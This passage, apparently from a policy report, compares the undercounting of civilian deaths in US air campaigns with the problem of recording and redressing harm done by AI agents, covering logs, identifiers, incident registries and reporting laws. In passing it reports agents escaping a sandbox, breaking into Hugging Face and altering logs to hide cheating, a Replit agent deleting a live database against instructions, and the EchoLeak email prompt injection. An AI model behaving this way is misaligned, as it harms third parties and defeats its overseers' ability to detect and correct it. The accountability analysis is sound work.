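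The team had 72 hours to make an initial assessment of each report. It typically rejected reports that looked like clear propaganda, or if coalition forces had carried out no operation in the area within 72 hours of the claimed time. If a report seemed credible or needed more work, the team wrote a fuller assessment.

Until spring 2019, a board of 10 to 15 people made these decisions, and most of its members came from the unit that had carried out the strike. One official told RAND that people who had helped identify a target as the enemy might be more inclined to believe that no civilians had died. Under the new system, a member of the mitigation team who had no part in the strike made the assessment with a legal adviser, and at least four coalition countries helped.

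Tracking seems to have reduced harm in Afghanistan, at least for a time. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), the main volume of the RAND assessment, explains that several commanders ordered an investigation of every possible civilian casualty. Between 2009 and 2012, reviewers pooled these investigations and looked for common causes. Forces changed their tactics in response, and both the number and the rate of civilian casualties fell.

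*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan began with troops mistaking civilians for fighters. As special operations forces harmed civilians less often, their missions also succeeded more often. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) also reports that forces in Afghanistan looked for options that put fewer civilians at risk without endangering the mission.

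Much of this evidence comes from one analyst, Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 military study of Afghan casualties and later the RAND assessment. The effect of counting is also hard to separate from the effect of commanders badly wanting the numbers to fall. But commanders could hardly have known what to change without the investigations, and troops on the ground could visit the places they had hit.

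### How the campaign against Islamic State judged reports

The United States and its allies began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, with few troops on the ground. There were many more reports of civilian deaths than in Afghanistan, and full investigations were slow, so the coalition relied on a shorter procedure called the credibility assessment.

As under the Pentagon's 2023 instruction, a casualty cell accepted reports from its own forces and from outsiders, including on social media, and compared each one with its record of strikes. It could close the case at that point if no coalition strike matched, if the report was too vague to identify a place or date, or if the only matching strikes belonged to Iraqi or other partner forces. Otherwise, an officer reviewed the available video, crew messages and strike records and decided whether the coalition had more likely than not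 killed or injured civilians. A commander could then order a full investigation but did not have to.

The military did not accept most reports of civilian harm. In one batch of 125 described by Small Wars Journal, the coalition accepted 16, rejected 106 and found three duplicates. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 assessments that *The New York Times* had obtained through information requests and lawsuits. The military had accepted 216 of them. It rejected more than half of the others because it found either no matching strike or too many possible matches. It closed about a quarter because they lacked details such as a specific location or a date within a 48-hour range.

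A high rejection rate does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. Some reports were bound to be false, and the Iraqi air force was bombing some of the same areas. Checking the reviewers' results requires a count that the military did not make.

### Official and outside counts

Airwars, a British non-profit organisation, collects reports from local media, social media, charities and armed groups, and checks whether the coalition was bombing nearby. According to Euronews (2018), its minimum estimate counts deaths that the coalition has confirmed. It also counts deaths on which at least two credible sources agree, provided that nobody disputes the claim and the coalition admits to a strike in the area.

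The US-led coalition had acknowledged 1,437 civilian deaths by March 2022 (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* puts the total at 8,264 to 13,360. An archived version of the page, Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, gives almost the same range and bases it on 1,538 incidents, about half of those Airwars had assessed. The other comparisons below come from McNerney and colleagues.

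| Place and period | Official count | Outside count | Outside method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, whole campaign | 1,437 deaths | 8,264–13,360 deaths (Airwars) | Grading local reports |
| Raqqa, Syria, June–October 2017 | 178 deaths, 62 injuries | 774–1,600 casualties (Amnesty International, Airwars and others) | Satellite images, local reports and three months of fieldwork |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 deaths | 490–1,118 deaths (Airwars) | Grading local reports |
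| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 deaths | 559 deaths (United Nations) | Interviews with victims, witnesses and officials |

Airwars mostly works from a distance, so it can repeat a false report or blame the wrong air force. General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote that Airwars' claims were often "unsupported by fact" and helped Islamic State, according to The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019). But Airwars can also miss deaths that nobody posts online, and its director thought weak local reporting might be making its figure for Iraq much too low. Michael McNerney, who led the RAND team, called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison", according to *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022).

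Site visits support McNerney. In about 37 percent of the cases the military accepted, journalists or charities had already investigated on the ground, and Khan found that the official death tolls in those cases roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases, Khan's own visits suggested that nearly twice as many civilians had died as the military acknowledged. Her sites were not a random sample, and she relied on witnesses' memories, sometimes years later, but she checked their accounts against death certificates, identity cards and hospital records.

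Some official figures were implausible even without a visit to the strike sites. Britain's Royal Air Force reported harming no civilians after dropping 3,400 bombs, according to Middle East Eye's *US-led coalition says more than 800 civilians killed in air strikes*. If each strike used five bombs, that would be 680 strikes. Even at the coalition's own low rate of one deadly strike in 157, about four of them should have killed civilians.

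The military can also make outside checks harder. In December 2018 the coalition stopped publishing the dates and places of individual strikes, so Airwars could no longer match them with local reports. The United States later gave Airwars the coordinates of 341 incidents in which it had acknowledged harm, according to Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL*. Those coordinates help people confirm the acknowledged incidents, but not find any that the military missed.

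### One comparison in detail

The most useful comparison covers only 103 airstrikes. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centres of two towns, Qaiyara and Shura, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of Mosul. They visited every place aircraft had hit while the group was in control. At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, studied satellite images, and checked reported deaths with local officials.

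They then sent the coordinates and likely dates to American air force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classed a strike as probably the coalition's if the log showed one within 50 metres. Thirty of the 103 passed this test, and six of those, or one in five, had killed at least 21 civilians. The coalition reported civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate among the 30 strikes was therefore about 31 times the official rate.

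The 50-metre test also shows how an official count can miss deaths. The analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. But the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. When the limit is widened from 50 metres to 600, 65 strikes match the log, and 15 of them killed at least 54 civilians. The wider limit adds nine deadly strikes and 33 deaths. Some of those strikes may have been Iraqi. For any that were the coalition's, a reviewer who trusted the log could have wrongly told the family that the coalition had not bombed there.

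These findings do not show that the coalition killed 31 times as many people as it admitted, because all three areas were built up and strikes on open ground are presumably less likely to kill civilians. If one in five of the 14,000 strikes in Iraq had been deadly, that would make 2,800, nearly twice the number of incidents in Airwars' estimate for both countries. Thirty strikes is also a small sample, but even if chance had doubled the rate, one deadly strike in ten would still be about 16 times the official figure. Khan and Gopal left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been worst. Three weeks after they published, the coalition had not replied publicly, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

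### Why the official count was too low

Reviewers relied heavily on video from aircraft, which cannot show people under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 2010 operations in Afghanistan, where video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. Video is better at showing people in vehicles or in the open, so it tends to miss casualties from strikes on buildings, which usually kill more people.

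The footage was also often very short. In January 2017 bombs killed 16 civilians in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, including three of Rafi Al Iraqi's children. The military saw no dead civilians in its 82 seconds of video from after the strike and rejected the report. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by *The New York Times*. An analyst who worked on strike imagery told Khan that superiors often had the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. If so, some of the undercounting was deliberate, but the other causes could produce a large gap without any dishonesty.

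A visit or a conversation would have corrected many of these mistakes. The 1,311 files record only one site visit, and interviews with witnesses or survivors in only two cases. The military's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that investigators might be unable to do either in hostile territory. That is a good reason to stay out of a city that Islamic State still holds, but a weaker one for not visiting after its recapture or not telephoning witnesses who have left. Reporters and Amnesty International's researchers managed to work in such places once they had been recaptured. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required both the view from the air and conversations on the ground.

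Reviewers also rejected reports over details that the victims could not supply or that the reviewers misunderstood. After a strike killed 11 mourners at a funeral gathering in western Mosul, an officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The gathering had been at the family's home, as a video attached to the report suggested. Reviewers rejected another report because of discrepancies in a witness's account of three bombs hitting an electrical substation, including when the third bomb fell. They accepted the case after reporters visited and told the military that at least 18 civilians had died.

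The military's own records were much less reliable than this strictness implied. An air force captain told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons fell. But staff typed some log entries by hand, and one coalition log listed only one of several strikes made near a bridge within an hour. An American operator told RAND that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much". After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to reconstruct three days of bombing to establish whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building, and few cases received that much work.

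The official figures counted some of the dead civilians as fighters. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took to be Islamic State positions in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among them. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers and found no evidence that fighters had been near the four houses where the villagers were sheltering. It is hard for a military to find this kind of mistake by itself, because it classifies the dead using the same belief that led it to strike.

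Victims had almost no way to correct the record. A coalition strike on Mosul in September 2015 killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Razzo had studied in Michigan, wrote good English and had relatives at American universities. The US embassy in Baghdad had no procedure for Iraqi victims, so he still had to present his evidence at its desk for American citizens. A military lawyer replied that there was "no way to prove that the U.S. was involved", although the coalition had posted a video of the strike on YouTube.

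In fact the coalition had accepted the case in October 2015, after one of Razzo's relatives wrote about it in a newspaper. It did not tell Razzo, and it left the deaths out of its public total. A spokesman later blamed the omission on "an administrative oversight". Razzo first heard from the coalition 17 months after the attack. In PBS NewsHour's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign* (2017), Khan asked what chance survivors had if they spoke no English and had never met a Western journalist.

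Finally, nobody had the job of comparing the cases. Often the unit that carried out a strike also reviewed it, and one such unit took a single paragraph to reject a report of up to nine deaths. The forms had no boxes for recurring causes of error. Lewis tried to analyse the files as a group for a 2018 review by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers, but he told Khan that the final report left out almost all his findings. The rate of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria had risen sharply over several years, and RAND found that the military made no targeted effort to monitor or reduce it.

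Some of the explanation is practical. Surveillance aircraft were scarce, and commanders needed them to find the next target. The people assessing civilian casualties were often junior, had no formal training and soon moved on. Urban said the military did the best it could in the circumstances, and that disagreement with outside groups did not make its effort less sincere. That may well be true of the individual reviewers, but the military could have given them more time, training and authority if it had wanted a better count.

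### Why the standard of proof matters

The "more likely than not" standard in the Pentagon's 2023 instruction was already in use during the campaign against Islamic State, when a report had to meet it to be considered "credible". Officials described it to RAND as a probability of 51 percent.

The instruction's rule that a report can be accepted without imagery mattered more, because reviewers had been applying a much stricter test. McNerney and colleagues found that reviewers often rejected a report when the military's video of a strike on a building showed no civilian casualties, even though such video usually cannot show them. In March 2017, for example, American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed 30 fighters were using. The military found no images of dead civilians and rejected the first reports. Human Rights Watch then interviewed local people and learned that civilians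 had been living in the school. The military reversed its decision when it received this evidence.

Suppose the military receives 100 reports that strikes on houses killed civilians, and neighbours' accounts make each report 70 percent likely to be true. About 70 of the reports will be true. If video misses the deaths in 19 of every 21 such cases, as it did in Afghanistan, it will show no deaths in about 63 of those 70 cases, or in the 30 where nobody died. About 68 percent of the 93 reports without supporting video will therefore be true. A reviewer who follows the official standard should accept all 100 reports, but one who insists on seeing casualties will accept only seven.

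Even a reviewer who applies the standard correctly can produce a bad total. If 100 reports are each 40 percent likely to be true, the reviewer should reject them all, although about 40 are probably true. If each is 60 percent likely, the reviewer should accept them all and will overcount by about 40 deaths. RAND therefore recommended publishing a range of estimates. A total can allow for doubtful cases even though the decision to pay any one family has to be yes or no. An organisation could also require less evidence for a small payment than for an official finding, and accept that it will sometimes pay the wrong person.

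It is unclear whether the instruction made the count more accurate before the Pentagon cut the programme.

### The same mistakes in a company that runs agents

Suppose the guesthouse complains to the travel company whose agent deleted its booking files. An employee searches the agent logs for the guesthouse's name at the reported time and finds nothing. The agent may have recorded the guesthouse's server only as a string of numbers, or the two businesses may be in different time zones. The employee replies that the company has no record of the activity, which is what the coalition told many Iraqis. If the agent had worked through somebody else's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the guesthouse might have complained to the wrong company.

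An agent's trace has some of the same limits as video from an aircraft. It may show that a command to delete files succeeded, but not that the files were a month of bookings. An agent that mistook the guesthouse's files for abandoned ones might also describe the deletion as routine tidying, and a reviewer who read only its account would probably agree. The company could find out by telephoning the guesthouse, and since it wouldn't have to cross a front line to ask, it would have much less excuse than the coalition for not doing so.

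If a complaint form requires a customer number, the agent's name or the exact time of the damage, most people with no connection to the company will be unable to complete it. Such a form can exclude people as effectively as the lack of an office in Baghdad did. The company should ask for whatever details the person has and take on the work of matching them to an incident. If the engineers who built the agent review the complaint, they will be judging their own work, as the boards in Afghanistan did until 2019.

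Someone also has to read the complaints together. One deleted file looks like a glitch, but 20 deleted by the same model might show that it regularly mistakes other people's files for its own. If someone at OpenAI had been responsible for comparing the May and June warnings, the company might have taken the second more seriously.

Companies often announce that they have found no evidence of harm to anyone outside the company. That is reassuring only if their records would have shown the harm. A company that kept no record of what its agents changed on other people's systems could make the same announcement however many servers the agents had damaged.

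Outsiders helped correct the American military's count. A 2018 review cited by McNerney and colleagues found that outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the military identified between 2015 and 2017. Bombs leave ruins and graves, and relatives usually know that an aircraft was responsible. People harmed by AI agents often can't tell that an agent was involved, so a group like Airwars may have no reports to collect. A company whose victims don't know whom to tell would itself have to find the harm that outsiders would otherwise have reported.

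## What a record of harm by an AI agent must contain, and who must see it

Suppose the travel company accepts that its agent deleted the guesthouse's booking files. The guesthouse still doesn't know why the agent did it, and a court would need to know that to decide who should pay. A log entry for the deletion won't show the cause, because the same command could result from a careless instruction, a badly trained model or a fault in the software around the model.

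### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation and other dangerous industries, where accident investigators work back from the final error to the conditions that made it likely. The paper identifies three kinds of cause for incidents involving agents.

System factors are present before anyone gives the agent a task. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task and include vague requests, tools with security holes, and web pages containing planted commands. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label and do not assume that agents think as people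 do.

All three could have contributed to the guesthouse's loss. The scaffolding may have had no check on deletions. The employee's deadline and the exposed password were part of the context. The agent may have overlooked the folder's name, mistaken the bookings for abandoned files, recognised the bookings and deleted them anyway, or tried to delete its own files and typed the wrong location.

The framework is meant to stop incidents recurring, but it would also help a claimant. The guesthouse can hardly decide whom to sue unless it can tell the causes apart. A missing check in the scaffolding suggests that whoever built it is at fault, while a reckless instruction suggests that the employee is. A court might still have to divide the blame, since most accidents have several causes.

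### What investigators need to see

The agent trace, which Ezell and colleagues call the activity log, is the most important evidence. It should include the web pages the agent read, the time of each step, and the inputs and outputs of the software around the model. Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component so that an investigator can see, for example, whether a safety filter missed a dangerous command or never received it.

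An agent's written reasoning may contain a false assumption or an openly stated bad plan, which would answer many of an investigator's questions. But the reasoning does not always match what produced the action, so the investigator should check it against the commands the agent ran.

Investigators also need documents about the system, including a record of the exact model version and recent changes. Even the developers may not know what caused a fault. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. In serious cases, investigators may have to rerun the incident, which requires access to the same version of the model with the same settings.

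The last category is information about what each of the agent's tools could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. This may be the most useful part of the record for the person harmed. A list of the files on the guesthouse's server before the deletion would establish the loss better than any account of the agent's reasoning.

Security researchers found that EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack, but they don't say whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. Without that information, it is hard for anyone outside Microsoft to judge whether the repair was adequate.

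Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted version in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators. But companies may not keep it long enough. In May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved business customers could arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. A guesthouse that noticed its loss after two months might find that the evidence was gone because of these ordinary storage rules.

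Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer when harm is more likely or would be worse, such as when an agent can spend money from a user's account. A deployer could also keep a separate record of just the commands that changed something in other people's systems, and store it for several years. This record would be much smaller than a full trace, cost little to store, and contain less private material.

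### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion altered some logs of their own activity. A deployer therefore has to keep its records where the agent cannot write to them. It can route every command from the agent through separate software that copies the command to storage before running it. The agent should have no password for that storage, and the storage should allow new entries but not changes to old ones.

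Even a secure log can be incomplete. If an agent starts a program on a stranger's computer, the deployer's log will contain the command that started it but perhaps not everything the program did next. The stranger's records may be the only evidence of the rest, which is another reason to contact the stranger quickly, before they wipe the machine.

### Harm the deployer cannot see

Many developers and deployers already monitor their agents, but usually only within their own systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one agent passing malicious code or instructions to another. The first agent's deployer sees the outgoing message but not the damage it does. Agents that people run on their own computers are even harder to track, because there may be no company in between to monitor them.

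Chan and colleagues propose a reporting system open to everyone an agent deals with, including other agents. An agent managing the guesthouse's bookings might detect an unfamiliar program deleting files and, within seconds, file a report that includes the time and the commands. The system would need tools to collect such reports, filter out worthless ones, and analyse and answer the rest. Existing schemes take reports only from humans, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, governments and companies were not committed to responding to reports collected by civil society groups.

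Filtering the reports is the difficult part, because agents can write convincing false ones in any quantity. An attacker might use these to distract a regulator from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that reporters could have to prove who they are, or at least that they are human. Either requirement would deter fakes, but requiring proof of being human would exclude the agents they hope to recruit, unless someone vouched for those agents. It would be better to let anyone report and use proof of identity to decide which reports to read first, because a strict requirement would also turn away some genuine victims.

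This is still a proposal. It would help most when a person or an agent sees the damage happen, and least when someone finds a file missing and does not know what removed it.

### From an agent to a responsible party

A report of harm is of little use if nobody can connect it to a deployer. The obvious clues, internet addresses and login tokens, are weak. Several people can share an address, and an address can change. A login token identifies an account on one service but cannot link an agent's activity across services, and the account may belong to someone whose password the agent found.

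Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each agent instance, meaning one agent working for one user, with its own history and tools. Agents at two travel companies would therefore have different identifiers even if they used the same model. If an agent divided a task among helpers it created, their identifiers could link them to the original agent.

The identifier must then lead to a legal person, because an agent can neither pay nor appear in court. Suppose the guesthouse's server had required an identifier before letting any agent in. It would have checked a cryptographic signature to confirm that the agent had not copied someone else's identifier, and stored the identifier with each command. After the deletion, the guesthouse could have taken the identifier to a trusted intermediary that held the deployer's name. The intermediary might have released the name or passed on a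 message. Like a number plate, the identifier would show whom to contact but not who was at fault.

The arrangement protects privacy fairly well, since strangers cannot look up the name themselves. But a leak could expose every user, and criminals could steal identifiers as they steal passwords. The larger weakness is that an agent shows an identifier only where a service demands one. The travel company's agent got in with a password it found online, and the server may have had no way to tell it from an ordinary program or a member of staff. Identifiers will probably work first on large platforms that can require them, and may take longer to help the guesthouse.

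### What the public collections contain

Until such systems exist, most knowledge of agent incidents comes from published reports. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed collection in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second reviewer checked them all.

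Three of the registry's fields matter most here. The first records whether harm was realised, which requires an actual consequence for an identifiable party. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. That incident counts as realised harm, while EchoLeak does not, because nobody documented any harm to a customer. The second field grades the agent's autonomy during the event, from an assistant to a fully autonomous system, regardless of how the product is advertised. The third records how the event came to light: as an attack or attempted attack in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a responsibly reported flaw, or a researcher's demonstration.

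How cases are disclosed largely determines what share of the records involve realised harm. Of the 202 attacks and safety failures, 179 involved realised harm, compared with 5 of the 285 reported flaws and demonstrations. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81, or 24 percent, involved realised harm. That share depends on which sources are included, so it does not estimate the chance that an agent will harm someone. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without them the share would be 31 percent.

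More autonomous agents may well do more harm, but this collection cannot establish it. Realised harm appears in 8 percent of the records for assistants and 54 percent of those for fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are reported flaws or demonstrations. Most of the difference disappears among attacks and safety failures alone, where harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant cases and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones.

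In the whole catalogue, 87 of the 184 harmful events were safety failures with no attacker to blame, which is a more useful finding for redress. Such records could also help claimants in a negligence case. A company whose agent deletes a database in 2026 will struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable if a public registry describes the same kind of deletion in 2025.

The older AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of harms, including those from biased algorithms and other cases where no agent was involved. It groups news reports about the same event into one incident and offers optional labels for harm, autonomy and technical cause. Kumar and colleagues instead require every record to address how the agent worked, what it could do and what triggered it, and they mark an answer as missing if the source doesn't provide it. This makes their registry better for comparing agent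 failures. The database is more useful for seeing how harms from agents fit among AI harms in general.

Neither collection normally has the agent's trace. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held, and there was too little information to analyse financial losses or whether the damage was reversible. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

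Public collections also obscure individual victims. The registry creates one record per event, however many people were harmed, so the July attack would probably be a single entry covering the Modal customer and the four account holders. Neither collection includes harms that nobody published, so companies with good disclosure practices may appear more often than companies that keep quiet, and may look worse as a result.

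### A complete record of the Melbourne case

The table below describes the waiting-list incident. The rows down to "Evidence" follow the registry and the framework of Ezell and colleagues. The remaining rows contain information that a victim would care about and that incident collections generally lack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Agent cancelled another customer's first place on the waiting list for an exercise class |
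| Date | April 2026; public in August 2026 |
| Agent and model | OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Deployer and user | Andrew Bird |
| Tool | The gym's booking API, which did not check who was making a cancellation |
| Causal role | The agent acted |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous: it chose its own steps within a task Bird had set |
| Route of disclosure | Safety failure with no attacker, made public by the ABC |
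| Realised harm | Yes, loss of first place; unknown whether this cost the person a class |
| Cause | Contextual: the missing check. Possibly also a bad decision by the agent, depending on what Bird had asked for by then |
| Evidence | Bird's account and the messages the ABC quoted; full trace not public |
| Who was harmed | One customer, known to Bird only by a user ID |
| Were they told? | No report that anyone told them |
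| What they asked for | Nothing known; they may be unaware that an agent was involved |
| What they received | Nothing reported |
| Who could repair it | The gym or its software supplier; Bird tried, but the API refused |

The software supplier might have remembered to contact the customer if it had seen an empty row in such a record. Recording what the person wanted is useful even when no money changes hands, because a later reader can then compare the request with the response, as with Hugging Face's request for the agents' traces.

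The person's name belongs only in a restricted copy. The public version needs to state, without identifying the person, that somebody lost a place and whether they heard about it.

### When the law requires a report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the largest AI models report certain incidents, and the European Union has a broader duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The table covers the main reporting duty in each.

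| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the victim be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; catastrophic harm; or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
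| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from having reason to believe an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law, involving a high-risk system | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | No |

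The state laws set a very high threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. All three shorten the disclosure deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A summary from the Illinois Senate Democrats confirms that the signed Illinois law kept both deadlines.

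These duties apply to developers of models above a set level of training compute. Neither the travel company nor Andrew Bird has a duty to report what the company's agent did. Members of the public can report incidents, but only of the same extreme kinds, and officials may choose whether to read their reports. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over a violation.

All three laws require a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the developer. This could help ordinary victims, though perhaps unintentionally, because the developer could use that channel to receive reports of harm by agents. The laws do not require it to investigate those reports.

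The European duty has a lower threshold for harm but covers a narrower range of systems. It applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that collects hotel prices or books exercise classes would normally fall outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the duty's purposes, but the reports go to national authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, and not to the people harmed.

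Its timetable has also become confusing. The Commission originally expected reporting to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law has moved the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have moved, but those sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, the reporting duty probably covers few systems. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents, and that duty fits what happened in July more closely.

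### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. Nobody died or was physically injured, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. The agents did escape OpenAI's control, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

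The law's exclusion for safety tests is narrower than KQED suggests when it adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the trigger for deception, and only when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. When it later emerged that agents had altered logs to hide cheating, someone could have argued that this was deception outside the exclusion. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that hiding a trick from an automatic scorer falls well short of that, which is a better argument for it than the exclusion.

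OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. A compulsory report to California would have added little for the people affected, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, from which the Modal customer would have learned nothing, and it says the first are due on 1 January 2027.

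State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but does not regard the work as finished. The law may work as intended as a warning system for disasters, but it is not a system for finding people who lost a server or a place in a queue. Lowering the threshold would not make it one unless the state also had to notify them.

### Confidential reports and public ones

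Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A report may describe an unrepaired security hole, reveal how a model works, or damage the reputation of a company that was more honest than its rivals. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and nobody could tell whether other developers' models had escaped too. Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies less reluctant to report and help the whole industry learn from its mistakes. They also think accountability will probably need some government intervention.

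State AI laws could make better use of aviation as a model. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports in time, but this protection does not cover accidents. A separate government board investigates those and publishes its findings. The law bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages but lets victims use the facts its investigators gathered.

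In aviation, confidentiality mostly covers near misses, and the public learns about crashes. The three state laws also make reports of death and catastrophe confidential, although victims and their families have the strongest claim to know about these. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is also weaker when reports are compulsory. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, so the state does not rely on goodwill alone. It still relies on companies to volunteer detail and to look for harm, since the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one happened.

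Ezell and colleagues point out that if only a regulator sees the full record, outsiders cannot check its analysis, and the regulator may lack the technical expertise to get it right. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. That would help researchers, but anonymised trends, like California's totals, would not help the guesthouse.

The guesthouse, however, needs only a private message, not publication. The message should give the time of the deletion, the files affected, the deployer's name and a contact. A company can send that without revealing its model's weaknesses to competitors. Data breach laws already work partly on this principle. In California, a business that loses people's personal information to a hacker generally has to tell them. But that duty falls on the business that was hacked, and no equivalent duty requires a company whose agent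 broke in to tell the people the agent harmed.

A sensible rule would keep near misses confidential but require private notice to anyone actually harmed. Like liability, a duty to notify could discourage companies from looking for harm. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to defend confidentiality that depends on victims not knowing they were harmed. If the deployer has only a victim's user ID, the operator of the affected system should have to pass the notice on.

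## Does acknowledging harm repair it, or replace accountability?

A private notice could identify whose agent deleted the guesthouse's files, but the guesthouse's owner might want more than information. Some people who study redress think much of what harmed people want is recognition, meaning that someone admits the loss happened and mattered, and says who caused it. Others think an organisation that expresses regret without accepting responsibility mostly protects itself, because it looks decent, the public loses interest, and nobody has to explain the decisions that led to the harm.

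Both sides dislike vague expressions of regret, but they disagree about whether an honest acknowledgement is worth much when no one is punished and no court has ruled. Three military cases help test this because the governments involved took very different lengths of time to admit what they had done and used different words when they did.

### Kabul: an admission after 19 days

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in a Kabul courtyard. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The military wrongly announced that it had stopped an imminent attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it "righteous".

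On 10 September, *The New York Times* published an investigation suggesting that Ahmadi had been loading water containers, not explosives. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, called the strike a mistake and apologised.

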